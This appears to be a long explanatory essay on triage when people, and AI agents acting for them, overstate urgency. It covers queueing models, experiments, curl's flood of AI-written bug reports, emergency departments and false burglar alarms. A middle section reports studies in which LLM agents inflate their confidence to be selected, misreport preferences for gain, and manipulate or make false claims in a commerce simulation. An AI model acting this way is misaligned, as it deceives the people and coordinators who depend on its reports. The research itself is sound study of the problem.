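Haviv and Winter design a similar chain to help a business earn as much as possible from selling priority. Their scheme quotes customers different prices. Customers quoted the lowest price will buy priority regardless of what others do, which makes it worth buying for those quoted the next lowest price, and so on until everyone has paid. The customers are then served in order of arrival, as if nobody had paid. People with weak scruples have the same role in the clinic as customers quoted low prices have in this scheme.

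### What happens in a real waiting room

The model assumes that patients never get better or worse while they wait, which isn't true of real patients. Oz and colleagues note that hospitals sometimes move patients up when their condition deteriorates, but often have no automatic way to do so and may depend on the patient to get in touch. The honest patient with a sore back who has waited four hours and now can't feel one foot would have to make a new claim, in words the doctor has already heard many times that day. The model therefore understates the harm long ordinary waits can do.

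Staff also don't keep strictly to two lines. Oz and colleagues cite observations from emergency departments where doctors became more likely to see patients as their waits approached a target. This resembles an accumulating priority queue, in which every patient's priority rises as they wait, and urgent patients' priority rises faster. A patient who has waited long enough in the ordinary line can overtake someone who has just arrived with an urgent claim.

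Letting priority build up as patients wait makes overstating less worthwhile. If urgent patients in the example gained priority twice as fast as ordinary ones, overstating would save a patient 24 minutes when everybody else is honest and 41 minutes when everybody else overstates, according to Kleinrock's formula for such queues, which Oz and colleagues also use. If patients would overstate only to save more than 60 minutes, honesty would be the only stable outcome. But truly urgent patients in the honest clinic would wait 29 minutes, up from 5.5 under strict priority. Under strict priority, they would wait 29 minutes only if more than 90% of the others overstated. A wider gap between the two speeds would shorten the wait for urgent patients but make overstating more tempting.

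When patients arrive faster than the doctor can see them, the formulas no longer apply, because the queue grows for as long as the surge lasts. Oz and colleagues show that strict priority can still protect urgent patients during a surge, as long as the doctor could keep up with the higher classes on their own. Under accumulating priority, everyone's wait grows, including that of urgent patients. But overstating can also remove the protection that strict priority gives. With 10% more patients than the doctor can handle, urgent claims would exceed the doctor's capacity once about 90% of the non-urgent patients overstated, and the urgent line would also grow without limit.

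Some patients leave the queue. *Strategic Queues with Priority Classes* (D'Andrea and Scarsini, 2026) models a queue in which people can refuse to join or give up after joining. In the model, only low-priority customers give up, since new arrivals can push them further back. In the clinic, such departures would limit the waits in the table, as few people would sit in an ordinary line for 500 minutes. They would also lower the load, which would weaken the incentive to overstate. But the patients who left would be those who had told the truth about being able to wait. Some would recover at home, and others might turn up at an emergency department.

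Doctors sometimes interrupt one patient for another, and the average wait is then no longer constant. By Chamberlain and Starobinski's formulas, it could rise by up to about 6% when only some patients claim priority, if consultations are equally long and the load is 90%. With interruptions and very uneven consultation times, a mixture of priority and ordinary patients can also be stable, but only if the load is below 50%, so the tipping point would remain in any clinic busy enough to need much triage.

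### Do people behave like this?

Everything so far assumes that people dislike lying and weigh that dislike against the minutes they would save. Estrada Rodriguez, Ibrahim and Zhan (2025), in *On Customer (Dis-)Honesty in Unobservable Queues*, tested both assumptions with controlled experiments and a model of a two-class queue. In the model, customers claim priority, the manager can't verify their claims, and customers dislike both waiting and lying.

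Participants were averse to lying, which supports the main reason for expecting any honesty. But their misreporting depended on the scheduling parameters, the rules for how the manager treated each kind of claim, and not on changes in waiting times. This is evidence against the arms race, which happens only if people notice that the ordinary wait has gone from 55 minutes to 99 and respond. If patients mostly ignore such changes, overstating may spread more slowly than the formula predicts, or stop partway.

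Agents might restore the missing link if they track waiting times as well as which wording works. This is a guess based on how agents work, since the participants in these experiments were people.

Estrada Rodriguez and colleagues also asked what a manager should do about lying. Under some conditions, the best policy is an honor policy, which gives priority to everyone who claims it. Under others, it is an upgrading policy, which also moves some customers who said they didn't deserve priority into the priority line. Upgrading breaks the usual cμ rule, which ranks customers by how much each minute of waiting costs them, divided by how long they take to serve. It reduces the advantage of lying because honest customers also have some chance of getting priority.

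In the clinic example, random upgrades would barely reduce the incentive to overstate for people who count minutes. If the doctor moved one in five ordinary patients to the urgent line at random, overstating would save 48 minutes in an honest clinic instead of 49, and truly urgent patients would wait about a minute longer. The policy looks more promising if people respond to the rules themselves, because a lie would raise an ordinary patient's chance of reaching the urgent line from 20% to 100%, instead of from zero to 100%.

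In *Truth-Telling in a Priority Pricing Mechanism*, Thami (2025) ran an online experiment that comes closer to a triage form. Pairs of participants competed for two appointments, one today and one tomorrow, and each privately learned whether their need was urgent. If only one claimed urgency, that participant got today's appointment. Otherwise, a coin toss decided. Today's appointment was worth $10 to an urgent participant and $3 to a non-urgent one, and tomorrow's was worth half as much to each.

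When claims were free, 49% of the non-urgent participants said they were urgent. Lying gained them 75 cents on average, so about half of them gave up money by telling the truth. Other participants had to pay 75 cents to claim urgency, which cancelled the average gain, and Thami told them that the truth would maximise their expected payoff, but 27% of them still lied when they weren't urgent. Among participants with urgent needs, 7% didn't say so when there was a fee, compared with 4% when there wasn't.

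Thami then tried to change what participants believed about each other. Some could earn extra money only if nine of the ten people in their group had been honest in an earlier task, and others only if nine had been dishonest, so each had a reason to act as though their group met the condition. With the fee, 18% of non-urgent participants lied when the bonus required an honest group, and 35% lied when it required a dishonest one. Without the fee, the figures were 40% and 46%, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

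In the game, claiming urgency raised a participant's chance of the earlier appointment by 50 percentage points, whatever the other person did. Those who paid the fee still lied more when they expected others to lie, which suggests that other people's dishonesty can itself make people less reluctant to lie. In a clinic, that reluctance could then fall just as the time saved by overstating was rising, and the tipping point would come before 20%. The evidence is thin, because the stakes were a few dollars, the effect was clear only with a fee, and none of the participants was ill.

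### Leaving some dishonesty in place

Ibrahim presented a version of the queueing research with random inspections at a seminar described in the University of Luxembourg's *Priority Queueing Systems with Deceptive Customers*. Customers again dislike both waiting and cheating, and the manager chooses how often to inspect them and whom to serve first. The best policy may still allow some dishonesty, even when inspections cost nothing. The later published article concentrates on the honor and upgrading policies instead.

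The result is surprising because free inspections would seem to remove any reason to tolerate lying. One possible explanation is that a dislike of lying deters people who can easily wait. Those who overstate anyway may be the ones for whom waiting is unusually hard, such as a patient with a minor complaint who will lose a day's pay. Letting a few of them through could then do more good than holding strictly to the two categories. This wouldn't apply to agents that overstate for every user, since their claims wouldn't help identify who finds it hardest to wait.

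Real inspections take resources, which strengthens the case for tolerating a little overstating. *Dynamic Mechanism Design without Monetary Transfers* (2026) recommends postponing verification until a claimant is about to be served, so that the allocator doesn't check people who won't be served. Even with that saving, going from 10% overstating to none in the example clinic would shorten each truly urgent patient's wait by only about half a minute. Each honest patient in the ordinary line would wait five minutes less, and each patient who had been overstating would wait about 49 minutes longer.

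## Evidence that AI agents and their users overstate

In the model clinic, the queue tipped into widespread overstating because agents made it painless or did it by default. Researchers have hardly tested whether real agents would do either when filling in a triage form, but they have tested agents on related tasks, such as competing for a coordinator's attention or ranking nursery schools for a parent. Outside the laboratory, the maintainers of one widely used piece of software have kept an unusually full record of what happened when AI-written warnings filled their inbox.

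### Agents competing for attention

*Strategic Calibration in LLM Multi-Agent Systems* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes the experiment closest to a crowded triage inbox. Six agents each search for documents that answer a query, then report the probability, from 0 to 1, that what they found is relevant. A coordinator passes on the work of the two agents with the highest reports. It sees the reports but not the agents' actual estimates, much as a triage doctor reads a patient's report of numbness but cannot examine the foot.

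The researchers tested six agents on 200 queries. Two agents ran on Qwen3-4B and two on Qwen3-8B, both small open models, and two ran on the much larger DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Each agent found documents and gave an initial confidence in their relevance. The researchers then kept the documents, evidence and initial confidence fixed and asked the same model to report its confidence again under one of three sets of rules. Under the neutral rules, nothing depended on the answer. Under the selection rules, the agent gained if it was one of the two chosen. The third set kept that gain and added a score for accuracy.

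A language model often gives a different number when asked the same question twice. Even in the neutral version, with nothing at stake, the second report differed from the first by 0.185 on average, either up or down. The researchers therefore measured exaggeration against the neutral reports rather than the first number.

| What the agent stood to gain | Average rise in reported confidence | Eligible agents that crossed the cutoff |
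|---|---|---|
| Nothing (neutral) | 0 | 0% |
| Selection | 0.218 | 95.8% |
| Selection, plus a score for accuracy | 0.070 | 51.6% |

A rise of 0.218 turns a confidence of 50% into about 72%. The eligible agents are those whose first number would have left them outside the top two, so they are the ones that could gain by exaggerating. Nearly all of them reported a number high enough to clear the cutoff. There were still only two places, so once almost all the agents had cleared the old cutoff, the places would tend to go to those that exaggerated most.

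To see how this could affect the results, Zhou and colleagues replayed the task with software that picked the most profitable report for each agent. In 65% of queries, neither of the chosen agents had found anything relevant, compared with 46% under a payment scheme that made the truth the most profitable report. Because software picked the reports, these percentages don't measure how the language models themselves behave.

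### Why a score for accuracy wasn't enough

The accuracy score in this experiment penalises the square of the gap between the report and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the documents are relevant and 0 if they aren't. An agent that believes the chance is q does best on this score, on average, by reporting q. If it reports q + d instead, its expected loss is d². Getting over the cutoff brings a fixed benefit, b. With the accuracy score multiplied by a weight w, exaggerating pays whenever

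b > w × d²

Suppose an agent believes there is a 40% chance that its documents are relevant, but must report 46% to be chosen. It exaggerates by 0.06 and expects to lose 0.0036 points. In these tasks, the benefit of being chosen (b) and the penalty weight (w) were both 1, so the gain is almost 280 times the expected loss. Raising w to 300 would have deterred this agent, but not one that was only 0.05 short of the cutoff. However heavy the penalty, some agent can be close enough to the cutoff to profit from exaggerating, because it gets the full benefit if chosen and the penalty for a very small exaggeration is close to zero.

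With these settings, even large lies raised an agent's expected payoff. An agent that increased its report from 10% to 90% would, on average, gain 1 point and lose 0.64. Every eligible agent therefore had a reason to cross the cutoff, but about half didn't. Some may have miscalculated, since 75.3% crossed when they were given a tool that listed the expected payoff of each possible report.

Agents with accurate beliefs can also overstate. In the replay with the accuracy score, the DeepSeek agents started with the most accurate beliefs and ended with the most distorted reports. Zhou and colleagues warn against concluding that one family of models is more strategic than another, since an agent whose honest confidence is low must inflate its report more to reach the cutoff.

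Same-day appointments are also all-or-nothing, whereas in Kartik's model a slightly bigger claim earns only slightly better treatment. If a clinic gives appointments to everyone whose reported need is above a threshold, a patient just below it can get one by adding a single adjective, and the clinic would struggle to punish such a small exaggeration.

The experiment is good evidence that some current models exaggerate when the rules reward it, but the 95.8% figure can't be used to predict exaggeration on patients' forms. These agents reported on the quality of their own work rather than a person's need, and the researchers told them what they would gain. A patient's agent would have to infer the stakes from its conversation with the patient.

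### Agents that lie when the rules reward it

A second experiment varied the rules more widely. Hoshino, Kitadai and Nishino (2026), in *Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?*, had agents apply for places on behalf of job seekers, students or parents. Each agent received its client's true ranking of five employers, high schools or nurseries and then submitted a ranking, which could differ from the true one. The agents knew everyone's preferences and how the places would be allocated.

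Under one set of rules, the organiser takes applicants in random order and gives each one their highest-ranked place that is still free. Lying about the ranking can't help an applicant, because the list is used only on their turn. AI agents submitted their true ranking 99% to 100% of the time. In earlier experiments with the same kind of rules, only 40% to 60% of people did.

The Boston mechanism, named after the city's former system for allocating school places, makes honesty risky. It fills as many places as it can from first choices, and those decisions are final. A student rejected by a popular first choice may find the second choice already full, so it can be safer to rank the second choice first. Agents often misreported their preferences under this mechanism, and in the cases the researchers examined, those that did mostly got a better place than they would have if everyone had told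 the truth.

The agents did not always follow the incentives. Agents running on Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash were typically truthful only 70% to 90% of the time under another set of rules that makes honesty the best strategy. Agents running on OpenAI's GPT-5.2 were less truthful when the same problem concerned jobs instead of schools. Both models are now well behind the best available. But the agents followed the incentives more closely than people usually do, and some named the mechanism and its best strategy in their reasoning even though the instructions mentioned neither.

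A ranking of nurseries isn't a claim of need, and a patient's agent wouldn't know what every other patient wanted. The agents in these two experiments can usefully be compared with the people in Thami's appointment game, many of whom told the truth to their own disadvantage. The agents were mostly honest when honesty benefited them, but they were much less reluctant than those people to lie when it didn't.

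### Misleading messages when stock runs low

Agents can also mislead without an explicit reward for doing so. *Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce* (Li, Acquisti and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulation in which agents, usually four at a time, run competing vending-machine businesses for a year. Each starts with $500 and pays a $2 daily fee. The agents can email one another to trade stock or propose deals. Their instructions tell them to run the business profitably, but don't encourage or forbid deception.

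Across 20 simulated years, agents running on 13 different models sent 2,583 emails. An AI judge classified each email, and software checked factual claims against the simulation's records. They marked 12.6% as misaligned, meaning the sender made a false factual claim, manipulated, threatened or tried to collude. Such emails appeared in every simulated year.

Low stock is the closest thing to need in this simulation, because an agent that runs short may depend on its competitors for supplies. The odds that an email was misaligned were 1.58 times as high when the sender's stock was in the lowest quarter for that simulated year. This would raise a rate of 10% to about 15%.

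This link is fragile. The odds ratio fell to 1.36 and 1.31 when AI judges from two other companies labelled the emails, and neither estimate rules out that stock levels make no difference. The ratio fell to 1.10 when Li and colleagues counted only the emails that all three judges had flagged. But it was still 1.51 when they compared each agent with itself at other times, so the link doesn't arise merely because the agents that ran low were also the dishonest ones.

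In an exploratory breakdown, agents with low stock were hardly more likely than others to make false factual claims (odds ratio 1.07) but much more likely to manipulate (odds ratio 8.61), which includes using artificial urgency and misleading framing. The ratio for manipulation is very uncertain and could plausibly be anywhere from 2.6 to 39. If the pattern is real, it resembles the sleeping foot case, where the agent misled the doctor without writing anything false.

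The false claims may often have been mistakes. Most were statements that a payment or delivery had taken place. The judge could examine summaries of the agents' reasoning for 131 emails with false claims and found no explicit intention to deceive, although a summary can omit such an intention. The agents could have checked all 137 false claims about payments against their bank records. An agent filling in a triage form after a long conversation could also misremember a symptom innocently, and the doctor would still have to deal with a false claim.

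The simulation also gives some evidence that overstating spreads. An agent's odds of sending a misaligned email were 1.65 times as high if the recipient had recently sent it one, and this link survived more of the robustness checks. Patients' agents don't normally write to each other, so they would have to learn about other people's exaggeration some other way. More capable models were neither more nor less likely to send misaligned emails, so there is little reason to expect the problem to disappear as models improve.

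### Sincere errors in both directions

An agent can raise a false alarm without trying to mislead, by misjudging how urgent a problem is. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy et al., 2026) tested OpenAI's health tool on 60 cases written by clinicians, each in 16 versions, and compared its advice with doctors' ratings. The tool did worst on the least and most urgent cases. It rated many minor problems as more urgent than the doctors did, but it also rated more than half of the true emergencies as less urgent.

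If patients' agents relied on judgements like these, some people with minor problems would ask to be seen at once, while some in danger would say they could wait. The total number of urgent claims might hardly change, so a practice that watched only the total could miss the problem. If a doctor responded to the false alarms by discounting every claim, that would make matters worse for patients whose agents had already understated their need.

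The test used written cases from early 2026, and newer models may do better. It measured the advice a chatbot gives a patient, whereas an agent would also choose what to tell the clinic. The agent's errors of judgement and its efforts on the patient's behalf could add up or partly cancel out.

### Doctors who exaggerated for their patients

People who speak for others overstated need long before AI agents existed. *Physician Manipulation of Reimbursement Rules for Patients* (Wynia et al., 2000) surveyed 720 American doctors about their dealings with health insurers. In the survey, 39% said that in the previous year they had at least sometimes exaggerated how ill a patient was, changed a diagnosis on a bill or reported symptoms the patient didn't have, so that the insurer would pay for care. Doctors were more likely to do this if patients had asked them to deceive an insurer, or if they believed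 good care required gaming the system.

These doctors could lose their licences or be prosecuted for fraud. Neither threat applies directly to an AI agent, although its developer or user might face penalties. The survey relied on what doctors were willing to admit, so the true share may have been higher.

Many of the doctors presumably thought their patients needed the care and the insurer's rules were too strict. Some of the exaggeration may therefore have helped people get treatment they should have had anyway. But the insurer could not tell those forms from the others, and a doctor who described every patient accurately put some of them at a disadvantage.

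### A bounty for alarming reports

The fullest record from outside the laboratory concerns computer security. curl is a free program for transferring data over the internet, and its lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, estimates that it has around thirty billion installations. Anyone who thinks they have found a security flaw in curl can report it to a small team, which decides whether the flaw is real and rates its severity as low, medium, high or critical. Like the triage doctor, the team must choose what to look at first before it knows which claims are true.

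In April 2019 the curl project began paying bounties of up to $10,000 for confirmed flaws. More serious flaws earned more, and a reporter who overstated one lost little if the team disagreed. This did little harm while a convincing report took skill and time to write. Once a language model could produce one in minutes, people sent in long, confident reports of nonexistent flaws and routinely labelled them critical. In a post quoted in LWN's *Stenberg*, curl's lead developer complained of people who "twist whatever they find into something horribly bad and a critical vulnerability".

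Before 2025, more than 15% of security reports described real vulnerabilities. During 2025 that share, which is the positive predictive value of a report, fell below 5%. The team then had to read more than 20 reports to find one real vulnerability, up from fewer than seven. Well-written false reports took the longest to dismiss, because somebody had to work through the code to show that the attack was impossible.

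The curl project tried to stop junk reports while keeping its bounty. It asked reporters whether they had used AI and banned people who sent in invented flaws. *curl Removes Bug Bounties* (Tsai, 2026) also quotes a notice that threatened to ridicule them in public. These measures were not enough. Most reports come from people who have never contacted the project before, and Stenberg notes that many of them use pseudonyms, so they have little reputation to protect.

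The team also could not reject every report written with AI without losing useful ones along with the junk. Tsai relays an estimate that more than a hundred AI-assisted reports had led to corrections.

The curl project stopped paying bug bounties at the end of January 2026. In its notice, quoted in TechRadar's *Curl will stop bug bounties program due to avalanche of AI slop*, the project blamed "too strong incentives to find and make up 'problems' in bad faith". This is evidence about people as much as about AI, because although models wrote the reports, a person had generally decided to seek a reward and submit whatever the model produced.

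### The same inbox without the bounty

The project also moved its security reporting from HackerOne to GitHub, and the number of reports then fell sharply. GitHub suited the team badly, so the project returned to HackerOne on March 1, still without offering money for reports.

Almost all the reports that arrived after that involved AI, but Stenberg (2026) writes in *High-Quality Chaos* that junk was no longer a problem. According to daily.dev's summary of the post, also titled *High-Quality Chaos* (2026), the volume of reports had doubled and the share of confirmed vulnerabilities was back to about 15% or 16%.

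Removing the reward might explain the recovery. People who invented flaws for money no longer had a reason to send reports, while people who cared about the software or wanted credit for a discovery still had one. The drop in February fits this account, although the move to GitHub may also have deterred some people. In mid-March, Stenberg (2026), in *[Daniel's week] March 13, 2026*, reported that nobody had questioned the lack of a reward.

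Better AI might explain it too. A model that can read the code properly and test an attack will report fewer imaginary flaws, whatever its user's motives. This improvement had begun before the bounty ended. In December 2025, Stenberg (2025), in *[Daniel's week] December 13, 2025*, noted that all three vulnerabilities curl was waiting to announce had been found by AI-powered tools. In an online poll mentioned by daily.dev, people from other large projects, including Firefox and the Linux kernel, described the same change. The end of curl's bounty can't explain the change in those projects, although an informal poll is weak evidence.

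The curl record alone can't separate the two explanations, because the bounty ended in the same few months that the tools improved. Separating them would require a similar project that kept its bounty while its reporters switched to the same new tools, or one that dropped its bounty a year earlier. If the bounty was the main cause, an allocator could reduce overstating by rewarding urgent claims less. If the tools were the main cause, the allocator might do better to wait for improved models, but only where the models' errors were genuine mistakes. More capable models could also make invented claims harder to detect.

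The curl project could withdraw its bounty and keep fixing flaws, but a clinic couldn't copy that solution directly because the reward for claiming urgency is the appointment itself.

### True claims that still overwhelmed the team

Better reports didn't reduce the team's workload. Suppose 100 reports used to arrive in a given period, and fewer than five described real vulnerabilities. If the number of reports doubles and 15% are real, the team has 30 vulnerabilities to deal with. It can close a false report once someone has refuted it, but a real one requires a fix, a test, a search for the version that introduced the flaw and a public advisory. Security staff elsewhere then have to decide, for each advisory, whether to update their own systems.

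The numbers kept growing after the spring. By June 12 the curl team had eighteen vulnerabilities waiting for the next release, up from thirteen a week earlier, according to Stenberg (2026), in *[Daniel's week] June 12, 2026*. The expectation in April was that curl might publish close to 50 in the whole year, already a record. Stenberg reports in *curl on OSS-Scanner* that the team had confirmed 81 by November. Curl had published 188 in total up to early May 2026.

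The team first responded by accepting no vulnerability reports in July 2026, except from customers with a paid support contract. Anyone else who found a dangerous flaw that month had to wait until August 3 to report it. From October 26, the team asked people to post flaws of low or medium severity publicly so that outsiders could help assess and fix them, and kept the private channel for high and critical ones. Stenberg accepted that this would give attackers a little more time to exploit the publicly posted flaws, and described the maintainers as overloaded and close to their limit.

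By this stage the main problems were the number of reports and their length, often hundreds of lines. But some of the people and tools behind the reports still overstated in a milder way, by rating real faults too highly. Earlier in 2026, about 43% of the reports described something that the team considered "just a bug", a fault that put nobody's security at risk.

A batch of reports from November shows that this can happen without a bounty. At curl's request, Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, scanned the code with an automated service and reported 45 findings as vulnerabilities. The curl team confirmed five of them and classed 36 as ordinary bugs. Three more weren't bugs, and the last had the facts backwards, so the suggested fix would have created the flaw it was meant to remove. The scan rated 44 of the findings as low severity and one as medium. Its main error was reporting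 ordinary bugs as vulnerabilities.

The 11% that the team confirmed isn't directly comparable with the earlier 15% or 16% because the maintainers had become stricter about what they called a vulnerability. This was partly because AI tools kept finding faults that would almost never matter in practice. A report that might have been rated low severity a year earlier could now get no rating at all. Stenberg points out that human reporters also find severity hard to judge, but they tend to overstate it. He describes it as "basically unheard of" for a researcher to understate a problem.

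Some reports deserved an immediate response. On September 15, a researcher at Anthropic used the same scanning service to report a flaw that could, under rare conditions, let a malicious server run its own code on a user's computer. The team confirmed the flaw within hours, rated its severity high and brought the next release forward by two weeks. The report included everything needed to reproduce the attack, so the team could test the claim itself.

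## Emergency departments and alarm calls as precedents

The curl team could run a reported attack on its own computers to see if it worked. A nurse in an emergency department can't test a patient's claim that thoroughly, but can at least see the patient. Police and ambulance dispatchers are a closer precedent, because they have long had to judge claims without seeing the scene. Burglar alarms, cars and phones place emergency calls automatically, and these calls are usually false.

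### What the nurse asks and what the nurse measures

Many emergency departments sort patients on a five-level scale. *Over-triage occurs when considering the patient's pain* (Lee, Park and colleagues, 2019) describes how nurses use Korea's scale, which runs from 1 (resuscitation) to 5 (non-urgent). The nurse first looks for immediate threats to life, such as cardiac arrest or shock. If there are none, the nurse starts from the main complaint and then considers vital signs, consciousness, pain, blood sugar and how any injury happened. Sudden, moderate abdominal pain, for example, is level 3. If two considerations point to different levels, the nurse should choose the more urgent one.

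*Can LLMs Rank?* (2026), which uses records from a Boston hospital, lists what nurses there write down when a patient arrives. They measure temperature, heart rate, breathing rate, oxygen saturation and blood pressure. The patient reports the main complaint and a pain score from 0 to 10. The nurse can also see whether the patient walks easily or winces.

Some symptoms are partly observable. The Korean guidance defines severe breathlessness as being unable to say more than one word at a time, which a nurse can hear. It has no equivalent definition for severe pain.

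Choosing the more urgent level protects patients who understate their need, since a dangerously fast heartbeat moves them up even if they say little. But normal vital signs don't automatically move a patient who reports terrible pain down, so the nurse has to doubt what the patient says to correct an overstated claim. Korean nurses learn to do this by comparing the pain score with the patient's face and heart rate.

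### Patients who know what to say

For *Non-urgent patients in emergency centres in Western Cape district health services*, Pather, Mash and van Hoving (2025) interviewed 20 senior doctors from 15 public hospitals and health centres in South Africa. Nurses there sort patients by colour, with red for those who need help immediately. Certain complaints can qualify a patient for a colour, as can abnormal vital signs. One Cape Town hospital fell far short of the target waits:

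| Colour | Example of a qualifying complaint | Target wait | Wait reported by one hospital |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orange | Chest pain | 10 minutes | 2 to 4 hours |
| Yellow | Abdominal pain | 1 hour | About 6 hours |
| Green | None of the listed complaints | 4 hours | Often 16 hours or more |

Some patients had worked out that they would be seen sooner if they reported chest pain, collapse, palpitations or shortness of breath. At this hospital, a patient triaged green who did so could save 12 hours, whereas overstating in the model clinic saved 49 minutes when everyone else was honest. Patients can also fake some of what a nurse observes. One doctor described patients who lay slumped in a wheelchair until the nurse had triaged them, then got up and moved to an ordinary chair.

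The doctor usually noticed during the consultation that the complaint didn't match the triage colour. By then it was easier to treat the patient than to argue, so overstating symptoms worked and had no penalty.

Staff themselves sometimes gave patients a more urgent colour than their condition warranted. Nurses moved up people they knew, or patients who were upset or had waited a long time. Family doctors referred patients as emergencies for back injuries that were weeks old. Staff at one centre believed that 60% of its yellow patients were really green, but the interviews don't show how much of that came from patients' exaggeration. There were also many stories of green patients who died in the waiting area or after being sent home.

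In London, health service bodies dropped a planned chatbot pilot in 2017 over worries that patients would overstate their symptoms. The chatbot, made by the company Babylon, would have asked people about their symptoms and directed those who didn't need a doctor to a pharmacist or to self-care. The Independent's *GP patients expected to overplay symptoms on NHS chatbot* reports that people in focus groups expected to use it mainly to see a doctor faster, and some warned that patients would game it. Babylon stressed that no pilot had ever taken place, so the focus groups are evidence only of what people thought they or others would do.

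Rog, a family doctor in northern England, writes in the column *Total triage as an antidote to selfish patients* that some patients answer follow-up questions on the practice's form by claiming "red flag" symptoms, the warning signs of serious illness, that they don't have. The largest claim backfires, as in the milder version of cheap talk, because the practice then tells them to go to an emergency department instead of giving them the urgent appointment they wanted.

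Patients may learn which answers lead a triage form to recommend emergency care. In a comment on Pulse's news story *Patients reporting life-threatening conditions through online tools, GPs warn*, one doctor joked that patients had learned to get through a widely used form by entering a pain score of 6, because a score of 7 or more produced advice to call an ambulance. If that is true, a 6 could come from someone in mild pain who is exaggerating or someone in severe pain who wants to stay at home.

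The news story is about patients whose forms made serious problems look routine. It reports an October 2025 survey of 431 family doctors and practice managers. One practice learned from a change-of-address form that a patient had been vomiting blood all weekend. Another patient used a non-urgent form to say he couldn't breathe.

None of these sources measures how common overstating is. Pather and colleagues asked doctors, not patients, why people with minor problems come to emergency centres. The focus groups discussed a hypothetical service, and the column describes one practice. Doctors may also have clearer memories of the patients who annoyed them than of those who answered honestly.

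### Patients who sincerely get it wrong

Patients can also overrate their illness when they have nothing to gain from doing so. Trivedi, Littmann and colleagues (2021), in *A Comparison Between Computer-Assisted Self-Triage by Patients and Triage Performed by Nurses*, asked 492 people arriving at a Canadian emergency department to answer a few questions on a tablet. Software turned the answers into a triage score, which neither the patient nor the nurse saw. The nurse then triaged the patient as usual.

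The software rated 65% of the patients as more urgent than the nurses did, and 8% as less urgent. It put 30% in the most urgent category, where the nurses put nobody. Since the score couldn't get anyone seen sooner, most of the higher ratings were probably due to honest misjudgement, although some patients may not have realised that their answers wouldn't count. Part of the gap also comes from the questionnaire, which was crude and offered few complaints to choose from.

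Patients also predicted whether they would need a hospital bed. Of those who expected to be admitted, 27% were, compared with 11% of those who did not expect it. The predictions removed only about 5% of the uncertainty about who would be admitted, as measured by mutual information. Among patients with heart or lung complaints, 47% of those who expected admission were admitted.

Even an agent that passed on its user's fears faithfully would therefore send many false alarms.

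### What happens when pain sets the priority

Lee and colleagues studied how well the Korean triage scale worked when nurses used pain scores to set the level. They examined the records of 16,716 adults who came to a large hospital in Seoul complaining of pain in the first half of 2016. The pain score had helped set the level for only 53% of them. The researchers counted patients as urgent if they needed an emergency procedure or operation, were admitted, died within seven days or went to the department's area for serious cases.

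Among patients at level 2, the second-highest priority, 41.9% were urgent by this definition when the pain score had been used, compared with 81.4% when it hadn't. Overall accuracy differed much less. The triage level combined with some basic patient details would rank an urgent patient above a non-urgent one 73.6% of the time when the pain score was used and 76.5% when it wasn't.

The study compared different groups of patients, and those whose pain score counted were younger and less likely to have come by ambulance. The researchers adjusted for such differences, but others may remain. The definition of urgency also depends partly on where staff chose to put people. But the gap at level 2 also appears in hospital admission rates, at 34% against 53%.

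Exaggeration may explain part of the result. Korean patients at levels 4 and 5 pay about twice as much for their care, so they have a financial reason to seem sicker. Anxiety can also make pain feel worse, and many people don't know what an 8 out of 10 means. The records don't show how much each of these causes contributed.

Ignoring pain would also have a downside. Among level 2 patients, 3.7% of those whose pain score had been used needed an emergency operation, compared with 2.2% of the others. Lee and colleagues also cite a study of another triage scale in which nurses didn't assess pain in about 68% of patients, amid concern that asking would lead to over-triage. If nurses don't ask, patients who are truly in severe pain lose the chance to report it.

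### How often triage gets it wrong

The largest recent count of mis-triage covers 5.3 million adult visits to 21 emergency departments in California between 2016 and 2020. *Evaluation of Version 4 of the Emergency Severity Index* (Sax, Warton and colleagues, 2023) compared each patient's level on the five-level scale that most American emergency departments use with the care they went on to need. It found over-triage in 28.9% of visits and under-triage in 3.3%. *Overtriage and Undertriage of Children Presenting to the Emergency Department*, a study of 74,564 children's visits for behavioural health, found much higher rates of 57.1% and 8.5%.

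Some over-triage is deliberate, because missing a serious case can be fatal. An aortic dissection is a tear in the body's main artery. When the tear is close to the heart, an estimated 0.5% to 2% of patients die for each hour after symptoms begin, according to *Emergency Department Triage Accuracy and Delays in Care for High-Risk Conditions*. Sax and colleagues judged triage with hindsight, so a patient with chest pain who needed almost no treatment counts as over-triaged even if the nurse was right to worry. The 28.9% therefore doesn't measure how many patients overstated their need. Language models also tend to overrate mild cases, as *AcuityBench* (2026) found.

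### Burglar alarms that police stopped believing

Burglar alarms are a precedent for how allocators respond when they have known for years that nearly every urgent claim is false. *Burglary reduction and improved police performance through private alarm response* (Blackstone, Hakim and Meehan, 2020) reports that 94% to 99% of the alarms US police respond to are false. Most false alarms come from faults or owners' mistakes. A response usually takes two officers about 20 minutes, so police spend 11 to 67 officer-hours for every genuine alarm.

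Most police forces have responded by giving all alarms low priority. Officers in Salt Lake City used to take an average of 40 minutes to reach one. The few owners whose homes were really being burgled waited as long as everyone else, just as a patient whose foot really is numb is treated like everyone else who reports a numb foot.

In December 2000 the city adopted verified response, under which police come only after someone has confirmed signs of a break-in. The owner can check in person or by camera, or the alarm company can send a guard, usually for $35. Police now give confirmed break-ins top priority, whereas burglaries reported by alarm used to be at the back of the queue.

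Police responses to alarms fell from 9,439 in 2000 to 898 in 2001. The average time from dispatch to arrival for top-priority calls of all kinds fell from 12 minutes 4 seconds in 2000 to 5 minutes 32 seconds in 2002, even though the number of patrol officers dropped from 239 to 198 in the first year. Blackstone and colleagues also estimate that burglaries fell by 26%, compared with a weighted mix of similar cities that hadn't changed their policy.

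This is the best evidence here that filtering out false claims helps people with real emergencies, but it comes from one city. Response times had been unusually slow in 2000 and hardly improved in the first year of the policy. Nearby highways were also rebuilt during the period. Blackstone and colleagues don't claim to have shown that the policy caused the improvement.

The results also depended on how strictly a city applied the rule. Over two years, false alarms reported to police fell by 97% in Milwaukee but only 7% in Broomfield, Colorado, which rarely fined anyone and let officers answer alarms when they had time.

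Cheaper checks work less well. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *Responses to the Problem of False Burglar Alarms* reports that phoning two of the owner's numbers before calling the police cuts false alarms by about 25% to 40%. The person who answers may be out of town and not know what is happening at home. Listening through microphones is much less reliable than looking, in person or by camera. In London, 80% of the alarms checked by microphone were still false, and in Fremont, California, 96% were. Fines tend to reduce false alarms only for a while and are often hard for cities to collect.

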